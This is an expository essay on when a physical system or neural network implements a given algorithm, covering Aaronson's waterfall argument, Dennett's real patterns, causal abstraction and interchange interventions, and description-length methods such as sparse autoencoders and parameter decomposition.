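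In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) suggests a test that detects such cases. His example is a waterfall, which turns each initial state of the water into a final state. With suitable labels for these states, the process can represent any rearrangement of a list of numbers, including one that encodes a chess program's moves. But to use the waterfall to play chess, we would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water and reading a good move from the final state. Aaronson conjectures that any program that plays chess with the waterfall's help could be replaced by one that plays equally well without it, using about the same time and memory.

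Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, met the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means a practical amount of time. One natural definition is that a problem is hardest if every other problem of this kind can be translated into it. But if the translation may itself take polynomial time, it can solve the other problem directly, so every problem qualifies as hardest. Theorists therefore allow only weaker translations, such as those whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

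Aaronson makes the same point about physical systems. He argues that the claim that a waterfall and a chess program perform equivalent computations is empty unless someone can show the equivalence using a procedure too weak to solve either problem. The paper map fails this test because f can find routes by itself.

One objection is that the labels could already contain the answers. If we wrote every whole number as a list of its prime factors, for example, factoring would take no effort. Aaronson answers that if the labels for the water contained the solutions to chess problems, we could no longer call the task just "simulating a waterfall". A more serious limit is that complexity theory mostly compares problems of growing size, whereas a physical device has one size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, even if that number is around 10^60. Aaronson replies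 that enormous constants rarely undermine such comparisons in practice. That reply is reasonable for chess, but it helps little with a wheel that has eight positions.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses description length to defend a moderate realism about beliefs. In his example, a program prints the same five black bars in six pictures of 900 dots each, with varying amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there isn't much noise, a rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions is shorter, but in the noisiest picture the list is so long that this method saves no bits. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone can find that description. Giving each picture a short name doesn't avoid the need for longer descriptions, because a system with names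 for all possible pictures needs names of up to 900 bits.

Two incompatible patterns can both be real by this standard, since each only needs a description shorter than the dot-by-dot record. Suppose a rule for plain bars takes 40 bits and gets 90 dots wrong. Stating the number of exceptions takes 10 bits and identifying them takes 418, for a total of 468 bits. A more detailed rule takes 204 bits but gets only 45 dots wrong, so its exceptions take 10 + 254 bits and the total is again 468. Both descriptions save 432 bits, yet they disagree about at least 45 dots, which one treats as part of the pattern and the other as noise. More data might break the tie, but the standard doesn't require choosing only one.

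Joslin (2006) used Dennett's idea of real patterns against Putnam's argument about automata in *Real Realization*. The idea works well for the rock. To describe its seven conditions using the labels A and B, we first have to list which conditions each label covers, and that list is as long as the original record. The labels don't shorten the description, so they don't pick out a real pattern.

The wheel is harder to exclude. A record of 10,000 of its steps takes 100,000 bits at 10 bits per position. Describing the record with the counter takes about a hundred bits, and describing it with M takes a few thousand, which is still far fewer than the raw record. We could object that M is a roundabout way of describing the wheel's turning, but this requires comparing M with the counter as well as with the raw record. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) changes Dennett's criterion in this direction. Its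 criterion is how difficult it is to interpret a system faithfully as showing a pattern, and it proposes that a short program can compute the interpretation if the system shows the pattern well. By this standard the wheel is a poor example of M.

Joslin also raised a problem for accounts that match physical states with machine states. Ordinary computers often run one machine as a program on another, and the mapping between their states can look very complicated. With virtual memory, for example, a program uses one set of addresses while the operating system stores the data at other physical locations and can move it as the program runs. If genuine implementations need complicated mappings, a simplicity criterion might reject them. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. One possible reason is that the computer keeps a table of where the data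 is, so a short mapping can refer to that table instead of containing a copy.

In another of Joslin's cases, a harmless virus calculates digits of π for a few steps on one computer, then moves to the next and takes the digits with it. Millhouse expects the simplicity criterion to identify the calculation on each computer. He is puzzled by what makes it the same computation over time, which the criterion doesn't address because it applies to one physical system at a time.

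### One device, several computations

Even with limits on the mapping's length and how much computation it does, some systems have several equally good interpretations. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the circuit computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the meanings, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The two mappings are equally long, and each holds for every input the circuit could have received. The swap also passes Aaronson's test, because exchanging 0 and 1 on each wire separately can't by itself compute AND or OR.

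Always reading the higher voltage as 1 would settle this case but not every case. Suppose a device has low, middle and high voltages, and outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. It computes AND if middle counts as 0 along with low, and OR if middle counts as 1 along with high. The unchanged device therefore implements both in the same run.

Shagrir bases his main argument for a semantic view of computation on simultaneous implementation, in which one physical system implements several automata at once. He argues that the system's physical structure doesn't determine which automaton matters, and that what its states represent helps to decide. For example, if the middle voltage stands for "no" in the larger system, the device is computing AND.

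The function with three values is a good description of the device, and Millhouse's discount would probably give it a slightly better score, since the machine is more complex and the mapping isn't any longer. A defender of simplicity could reply that the device really computes this function, and that AND and OR just ignore some of the detail, but those two descriptions are still true. The device can implement both AND and OR, just as an object can have both a length and a weight, so the tie is a problem only for someone who insists that the device performs exactly one computation.

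### Which language measures simplicity?

Millhouse notes that the invariance theorem limits the effect of changing the language, but the effect can still matter. If a language has a built-in 20-bit name for M's rule, the interpretation of the wheel as M falls from 3,200 bits to 220, while the circuit's stays at 100. M itself then takes 20 bits to describe, so the scores become −200 for the wheel and −80 for the circuit. The circuit still scores higher, but its lead falls from 3,100 bits to 120.

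A deeper problem is that which mapping is simpler depends on how we name the physical states. If we numbered the wheel's eight positions 0, 1, 6, 7, 4, 5, 2, 3, we could read the scrambler's states directly from the wheel, and the counter would need the complicated mapping. Chalmers's doubt about natural states therefore also applies to the choice of names. Bennett argues more generally that simplicity is a property of form, whereas how well a model generalises depends on function.

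The wheel's positions 2 and 3 are next to each other in space, and a small push moves it from one to the other. Physicists had reasons to describe objects by position and voltage long before anyone asked which computations those objects implement. A language based on those descriptions is less suspicious than one designed around the scrambler, though it may not be the only reasonable choice.

The problem is worse if implementing a machine *means* having a simple interpretation as that machine. Implementation would then depend partly on the language used to describe the mapping, and the paper map would by definition count as a good implementation of a route-finder. Nobody could establish some facts about implementation, because there is no general way to prove that a shorter mapping doesn't exist.

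It seems more plausible that simplicity is evidence of which computation a system performs. If the interpretation is much shorter than the machine, the inequality above shows that the physical system must contain information about the machine's rule. The circuit contains this information in its wiring, which would work the same way if everyone switched to another language. But a system can contain information without computing with it, as the paper map contains information about the walls without comparing routes. So we also have to check which steps the system performs and which the mapping performs.

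### Labelling schemes

Curtis-Trudel doubts that we should use a single rule to choose between interpretations. In his view, a system implements a machine only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states into types and assigns mathematical values to those types. Once we fix a scheme, whether the system implements a given machine is an ordinary empirical question. Computational descriptions are therefore not trivial, even if Putnam is right that every sufficiently complex object implements every machine under some scheme.

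He compares this with Frege's remark about a pile of playing cards. We get fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting arbitrary, because the conversation usually makes clear what to count. Similarly, engineers group a circuit's voltages by the stable states they designed it to have, and neuroscientists look for groupings that fit what they know about the brain. Simplicity can be one reason to choose a scheme, along with explanation and successful prediction. Suppose we want to know which route-finding algorithm a robot implements. We can find a scheme to fit any path it has already taken, but schemes differ in how well they predict its path through a new obstacle course.

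Curtis-Trudel accepts that this has a drawback. The schemes that suit digital computers may not apply to brains, so researchers in different fields could disagree about what computes only because they use different schemes. He thinks they can usually avoid such disagreements by stating which scheme they mean.

The comparison with cards works well for the device that computes both AND and OR, because the choice of scheme determines which of two real features of the device we are describing. It works less well for the rock. Even with a unit as odd as the half-card, we have to look at the pile to find out that it contains 104 of them. When someone interprets a rock as a chess player, the labels already contain the moves, so we learn nothing more about the game by looking at the rock. Putnam's labels also cover only the conditions the rock went through before 12:07, so we can't use them to predict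 its condition at 12:08.

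## Does matching a network's internal steps single out one algorithm?

Causal abstraction, a method researchers use to interpret neural networks, already includes Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals. To test whether a network runs an algorithm, researchers change something inside the network and check whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. Like Millhouse's criterion, the method needs a function that translates the system's internal states into the algorithm's states, and the researchers have to choose that function.

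### Swapping internal states

Suppose two small networks choose between a left and a right route. Each route has two legs, and both networks always pick the shorter route. The adding network has one hidden unit for the length of the left route and one for the length of the right route, and it picks the route with the smaller number. The subtracting network has one hidden unit for the difference between the first legs (left minus right) and one for the difference between the second legs. It adds the differences and goes left if the total is negative. Only the adding network computes the length of either route.

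| Input | Left route | Right route | First-leg difference | Second-leg difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | −2 | 0 |
| Y | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | −4 | −3 |

The test has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm with named intermediate variables. Here it is "compute the left length and the right length, then choose the shorter route".
2. Choose an alignment map, which translates the network's internal states into those variables. The simplest map takes the first hidden unit as the left length and the second as the right length.
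3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the state that stands for one variable. Then run it on another input, the base, but replace that state with the recorded one.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

With Z as the base and Y as the source, the algorithm compares a left length of 8 with a right length of 9 and goes left. The adding network does the same. The subtracting network adds 4 and −3, gets 1 and goes right, so the algorithm predicts its choice incorrectly.

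Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Three inputs give nine pairs of base and source. The adding network matches on all nine, for an IIA of 100%. The subtracting network also fails with Y as the base and X as the source, so it matches on seven, or 78%. The wrong algorithm scores this high partly because three of the nine pairs swap an input with itself, which changes nothing.

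Larger networks rarely keep a variable in a single unit, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which trains the map by gradient descent. The method applies a reversible transformation to a layer's activations, swaps some of the transformed numbers, and then reverses the transformation. Their transformation is linear, essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

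### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, some map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem covers swaps of states that real inputs produce, which are the swaps researchers normally use. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
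- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The subtracting network shows how the proof works. Suppose the map translates its internal state on X into the code (1, 1), its state on Y into (2, 2) and its state on Z into (3, 3), where the first number stands for the left length and the second for the right length. Swapping the left length from Y into Z gives the code (2, 3). No input produces this code, so the map can translate it back into any unused internal state. We choose one that makes the network go left, as the algorithm requires. After we do the same for the other five mixed codes, the IIA is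 100%, but the map now contains the algorithm's answers and the network only reads them out.

The same trick would work for any other algorithm that gets X, Y and Z right, because we would only have to change the six stored answers. The general proof applies the trick layer by layer. A layer's possible states form a continuum while the inputs can be listed, so there are always enough unused states.

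The assumption that no two inputs share an internal state is less demanding than it sounds. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to one of their small networks and found no two with the same state.

The last assumption matters because swapping an input with itself doesn't change the network's output, so if the network is wrong about that input, the swap fails under every map. But almost no pairs in a large random sample contain the same input twice, so a network that can't do the task may still get a nearly perfect score.

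### Networks that have learned nothing

This happened when Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If the model uses this algorithm, swapping the result of that check between two sentences should make it name the giver instead whenever the giver is named first in one sentence and second in the other.

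The experiment used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on untrained, randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their untrained versions, perhaps because late training had made the relevant information harder to extract.

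The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Non-linear maps with one or two layers reached that score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

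Another task used 16 numbers in four groups. The network had to determine whether the statements "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" were both true or both false. A trained network with three hidden layers did this with over 99% accuracy. When used to match this network to an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, linear maps scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear maps scored close to 100% at all three. The most complex map still scored over 80% on an untrained network.

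The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and training may not find it. One algorithm for the same task stores the first group of numbers and does everything else in the final step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. A map trained on 1,280,000 swaps got no more than 55% of those same swaps right. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps got over 99% of them right, which suggests that it memorised the answers and that the larger set had too many to memorise.

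### Thousands of explanations for one network

Several explanations can pass even when the maps are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. A circuit here is a part of the network that gives the same outputs by itself as the whole network does.

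They found 85 perfect circuits, then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit so that the gates fit the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that matched it. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 different maps with an IIA of 100%, even after excluding maps contained in a larger one.

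As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one map. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

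Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of these differences are small. In another XOR network, four of the 56 formulas they tested had perfect maps. One was "not (A and B), and (A or B)", and another was "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", which is logically equivalent but has the negations in different places. The test rejected the other 52 formulas, so with simple maps it does rule out many candidates.

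They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in that network, which show where some of the ambiguity comes from. One unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. If we count the unit as on above −0.003, it computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. If we count it as on only above 0.321, it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The device with three voltages had the same ambiguity. A variable with three values, for the number of inputs that are 1, would describe the unit without requiring us to choose a threshold, but the search allowed only variables with two values.

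### The full bill

These results suggest charging for the alignment map as well as for the algorithm. The total description length would then be

L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(errors given both),

where the errors are the swaps the algorithm predicts incorrectly. This is the two-part code again, with L(H) split between the algorithm and the map. The split shows which of them contains the answers.

Suppose we test the subtracting network on 1,000 inputs, no two of which give the same pair of differences. That gives a million pairs of base and source. The network goes left or right in each, so recording the results directly takes a million bits. Assume that either algorithm takes 200 bits to state, and that matching variables to units one by one takes 20 bits. Stating the number of failures takes another 20. If the adding algorithm fails on two swaps in nine, as before, identifying the failures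 takes about 764,000 bits.

| Algorithm proposed | Map | Algorithm (bits) | Map (bits) | Errors (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting | Unit by unit | 200 | 20 | 20 | 240 |
| Adding | Unit by unit | 200 | 20 | 764,000 | 764,000 |
| Adding | Memorised | 200 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Adding | Runs the algorithm itself | 200 | 500 | 20 | 720 |

The memorised map has to store a left or right for each of the 999,000 mixed codes, and it must also list the 1,000 internal states it recognises. That takes at least a million bits, so its perfect IIA saves nothing compared with writing down the results. (A different map means different swaps, so the results being described aren't the same in every row. It is safest to compare each total with the million bits for a plain record.)

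The last row is more worrying, because here the alignment map computes the answers, as f did with the paper map of the maze. It identifies the input from the internal state, runs the adding algorithm and picks an internal state that gives the required output. This might take 500 bits, mostly for a second copy of the algorithm and instructions for finding the states. The total of 720 bits is longer than the correct explanation but still far shorter than a million bits. Someone who hadn't thought of the subtracting algorithm would conclude that the network adds up routes.

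Choosing the explanation with the shortest total description, counting both the algorithm and the map from the network to the algorithm, can even lead us to conclude that a network that looks up its moves is searching. The table network for the 100 × 100 maze stores almost 20,000 bits of moves, and a correct account of its steps has to include them. "It searches" takes 813 bits if the maze layout is given. Suppose the map contains the search again, along with instructions to read the current cell from the active unit and to activate some unit that stores the required move. If the map takes 1,200 bits, the total is about 2,000 bits, a tenth of the length of the correct description.

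Counting bits also doesn't help much when the explanations are all short. Méloux and colleagues say that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. One more unit might add ten bits to the description, and a ten-bit difference fails the margin test.

### Limiting what the map can do

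Aaronson's rule about the waterfall suggests a better fix: require a map too weak to carry out the algorithm itself. Linear maps mostly meet this requirement, because they can rotate and stretch activations but can't compare two numbers and choose the smaller.

The task with four groups of numbers shows why this matters. After the third layer, the network as Sutter and colleagues define it has only one linear step left before it chooses an answer. Suppose a linear map puts the first equality in one part of the layer and the second in another. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is then a sum f + g, with f from the first part and g from the second. The right answers require

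f(true) + g(true) > 0 and f(false) + g(false) > 0,

f(true) + g(false) < 0 and f(false) + g(true) < 0.

Adding the inequalities in each line gives the same sum on the left, which would have to be both positive and negative. So a linear map gets at least one of any such four swaps wrong, and its IIA can't exceed 75% if true and false are equally common. The non-linear map scored nearly 100% at this layer, so the map itself must have computed part of the comparison between the two equalities.

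This is a reason for using linear maps that doesn't depend on networks storing information linearly. Researchers have found exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map can still do the linear steps of an algorithm itself. If a layer only copies the four legs of the two routes, a linear map can add the two left legs and find a "left length" that no unit has computed. Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, which suggests these maps had also learned part of the task.

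The number of values needed to specify a linear map depends mainly on how much of the layer it swaps. Picking out one direction in a layer of 1,024 units takes 1,023 numbers, or about 8,200 bits at 8 bits each. Picking out half the dimensions takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits. In the Pythia experiments, the maps swapped half the dimensions and were trained on a million swaps. Even a linear map of that size would, by this count, take more bits to describe than a plain record of one million left-or-right results. The count is only an upper limit, since a map might work just as well with less precise numbers.

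We can test the map on unseen inputs instead of counting its parameters. We could train it on some swaps, use it to predict the result of the next one, then train on that one too, and add up the bits needed to correct its predictions. A map that only memorises would need about one bit for every new swap. Sutter and colleagues mention similar methods from an older debate about probes, where the concern was that a powerful probe could learn a task itself instead of finding what the network encoded. One proposal was to measure a probe's description length, and another was to measure how well it could memorise.

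Unseen inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way, though. The map scored perfectly on random language models with sentences it hadn't trained on, so it had done more than memorise sentences, but those sentences used names it had seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA was low. Apparently, the map had learned the task for one set of names and hadn't found a general algorithm in the network.

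Repeating the test on an untrained network with the same architecture also helps. If the same kind of map scores just as well there, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation must contain enough detail to reconstruct what each part of the network does, within some tolerance. The explanation "This layer detects who gave the mango" would fail this requirement for a random network, because nobody could reconstruct the layer's function from it.

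### Does there have to be one right answer?

Méloux and colleagues recount an exchange in which Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway, and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets us predict and control the network. That is a good reply if the aim is control, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a network searches when nobody is interfering with it, because a dormant pathway plays no part in the network's ordinary choices.

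In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. They see causal abstraction as compatible with this view because it allows descriptions at several levels.

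This seems right for the unit that computes either NAND or NOR, and for an algorithm described in more or less detail. But the adding and subtracting algorithms imply different things about what the subtracting network computes before it chooses. Lengthening the first leg of both routes by 1 changes both route lengths but not the values of the network's two hidden units. So those units don't hold the length of either route, whatever we want the explanation for.

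## What do methods that minimise description length find in real networks?

To test whether a network adds up routes or subtracts them, someone first has to think of both algorithms. Nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for a language model, so some researchers divide the network into parts and then ask what each part does. There are endless ways to divide it, and several recent methods use description length to choose one.

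### Sending activations as a message

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called features, from a long list called a dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder adds up the weighted features to approximate the activations. Training usually rewards accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features. Researchers use the number of active features as a proxy for whether people can understand them, which is harder to measure.

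Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed description length as a better stand-in. They imagine sending the activations to a friend. For each token of text, they send a list of the active features and their strengths, but they need to send the decoder only once. This is close to the two-part code, with the decoder as the hypothesis, except that nobody corrects the remaining errors if they are below a fixed tolerance. If L0 features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the list takes at most about

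L0 × (B + log2 D) bits.

One autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Identifying the active features and giving the strength of each in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues say the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

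Sparsity alone would favour a lookup table over a dictionary with 65 active features. The table would have a separate feature for every possible text, so only one would ever be active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the autoencoder's training texts were 128 tokens long, so D would be 50,257^128 and log2 D would be about 1,999. The paper gives the description length as 13,993 bits per token, which is 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds the two numbers, giving 2,006 bits. This is longer than the ordinary autoencoder's description but shorter than that of the plain activations. The better reason to reject the table is the size of its decoder, which none of these figures includes. Leaving the decoder out is reasonable for 25,000 features and a large dataset, but not for a dictionary with more than 10^600 entries.

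Sparsity also favours wide dictionaries in less extreme cases. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. The autoencoder could split them into three features: A without B, B without A, and both together. The average number of active features then falls from 0.20 to 0.19, so sparsity favours the split. But if the code accounts for how common each feature is, the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If A and B nearly always occur together, say on 9% of tokens, splitting shortens the description to 0.598 bits, so a feature for the combination makes sense.

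Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with the same error. When many features were active at once, the features were small fragments of digits. When very few were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The features of the autoencoder with the shortest description were pen strokes that could belong to several digits, and a person might describe the digits the same way.

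That result is encouraging, but activations are only the results of a computation. An autoencoder might show that a layer holds a number for each of several routes, but we need to look at the weights to learn how the network calculated those numbers and whether it compares them.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length:

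θ = P1 + P2 + … + PC.

Each P is a component. A component can include weights from many layers, and several components can share a weight. The aim is for each input to need only a few components. If one component of a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should affect the model's text about the sky but not its text about chess.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It measures simplicity partly by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to a single pattern in its input and produces a single pattern in its output, and the rank of any other matrix is the number of rank-one matrices it takes to build it. APD adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

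1. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
2. The minimality loss depends on the input. APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k components that contribute most, and runs the network with only their sum. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
3. The simplicity loss penalises components that use more ranks or more layers than necessary. Gradient descent can't work with a count of ranks, so APD uses a smooth substitute.

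"Faithfulness" here means only that the components add up to the weights. It doesn't yet mean that the network uses them as separate parts.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose parts they already knew. One network compressed five inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructed them, using a separate column of weights for each input. APD found five components that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions, but the components were about 11% too small. In a second network, with 40 inputs and ten hidden units, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix, can't find more than two parts in the first network or ten in the second.

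Another network had only 50 neurons but approximated 100 functions, one for each input. APD found a component for each function, although some components also partly computed a second one. Switching off half of the components usually made little difference to the output as long as the component for the current input stayed on. When the neurons were divided between two layers, APD still found components for the individual functions, but more of the components computed two functions.

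APD takes a lot of memory, because each component is as large as the whole network. It also requires researchers to choose k, the number of components an input needs, which they usually wouldn't know. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses both problems. Its method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, and trains a function to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each subcomponent is for a given input.

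SPD multiplies a subcomponent with importance g by a random number between g and 1, and is trained to keep the network's output the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0. SPD found the known parts in all of APD's toy models, and in two harder ones, without making the parts' magnitudes too small.

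### A copying circuit and two facts about sport

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained on a copying task. A special token appears twice in a sequence, and the network has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. The network first records, at the position after the first special token, which token came before. Then, at the second special token, it finds that position and copies the token there.

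SPD recovered this circuit. Five of the six decomposed matrices used one subcomponent each, and the sixth used 11, probably because it has to encode which of 128 tokens is present. The decomposed network's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention patterns were noticeably different, so a decomposition can reproduce a network's outputs well without reproducing its internal steps.

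Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2-small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing two of them, one for each of Bryant's names, made "basketball" much less likely, and suppressing one for "Woods" did the same for "golf". Predictions on unrelated examples hardly changed. The model could still name Tiger Woods when the prompt asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

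This is good evidence that those subcomponents matter for the two facts, but two sentences reveal little about the rest of the model. Christensen and Smith also found that with so little data, most of the decomposition is unused, and training can build a new, smaller circuit there that the original network doesn't contain. That would give a shorter description of the wrong computation. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the new parts had to work alongside the original ones.

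### An invented component for every input

The most developed of these methods is adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It builds on SPD and has four requirements:

- The components are parameter-faithful, so they add up to the network's weights.
- They are minimal, so each input needs as few of them as possible.
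- They are mechanistically faithful, so any set that includes the important components for an input gives the right output, whichever others are also on.
- They are simple, so each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

A counterexample in the paper shows why mechanistic faithfulness is necessary. Suppose that for every input in the dataset, we invent a component that gives the right output on that input, and we call it important only there. We then add one last component so that the components sum to the network's weights, and we call it important nowhere. This description reproduces every output and needs only one component at a time. But it is a lookup table, and we could write all of it except the last component without looking inside the network.

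For example, suppose a network with weights (2, 3) outputs 2a + 3b for inputs a and b, and the dataset contains three pairs (a, b).

| Input (a, b) | Output | Genuine components needed | Invented component needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 8) |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 3) | (−6, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 5 | (2, 0) and (0, 3) | (9, −4) |

The invented components add up to (5, 7), so a last component of (−3, −4) brings the total back to (2, 3). Each invented component gives the right output by itself. For example, (9, −4) gives 9 − 4 = 5 on the third input. The invented description is also sparser, because it always needs one component, while the genuine one needs 1.33 on average. Minimality alone would therefore favour the lookup table.

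For the input (1, 0), the invented description gives 2 when only the important component, (2, 8), is switched on. If we also switch on (9, −4), the output is 11. The genuine components pass the same test, because switching on (0, 3) adds nothing when b is zero. The invented description also gives 2 with everything on, because the errors cancel, so we have to test combinations with only some of the other components on to see that something is wrong.

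The requirement also lets us combine explanations of different inputs. The genuine components for the first two inputs add up to (2, 3), which gives the correct output on both. The invented ones add up to (−4, 11), which wrongly gives −4 on the first input and 11 on the second. For a new input such as (2, 1), the genuine components correctly give 7, but the invented description has no component.

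Testing every combination would take far too long, so VPD samples some ablations at random, as SPD does, and chooses others adversarially. An optimiser looks for the partial ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that change the output most, and training then reduces that change. Without the adversarial samples, Bushnaq and colleagues could find ablations that made the network's predictions worse than random.

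### What happens to a real lookup table?

Testing a decomposition by ablating its unused parts in any combination rules out a lookup table that the network doesn't contain, but it doesn't rule out one that the network actually uses. In the table network for the 100 × 100 maze, each cell activates its own hidden unit, and the unit's outgoing connection selects a stored move. A decomposition with a separate part for each cell passes the test because the parts for all the other cells do nothing on that input, so we can switch them on or off in any combination without changing the output.

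Parameter decomposition looks for short descriptions only among those made from the network's own weights. The 813-bit search program doesn't appear in this decomposition, because no part of the weights runs it. This improves on choosing the shortest program that reproduces the network's behaviour, a method that wrongly describes the table network as searching.

The table network also shows why rank isn't enough to measure simplicity. Its outgoing connections form a matrix with four rows, one for each move. We can write that matrix as four rank-one subcomponents, such as "go up at all these cells", each containing about 2,500 table entries. Each input needs only one of these subcomponents, just as it would need only one of 9,999 separate entries, so the two descriptions are equally minimal.

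VPD addresses this with a penalty on subcomponents that many inputs use. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on s inputs is s × log2(1 + s). Over one visit to every cell, the penalty would total about 113,000 for the four large subcomponents and 9,999 for the separate entries, so it favours dividing them. The justification is also about bits, because a subcomponent that affects more inputs needs more precise numbers to keep the total error small. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

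### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a large collection of text and decomposed its 24 main weight matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained in use. Each token needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2%.

Many of the subcomponents were easy to interpret. For example, one was active on the word "it" and another on forms of "to be", and together they helped the model attend from the verb back to the pronoun. Subcomponents in the attention layers usually spanned several attention heads, the units researchers have mostly studied in those layers.

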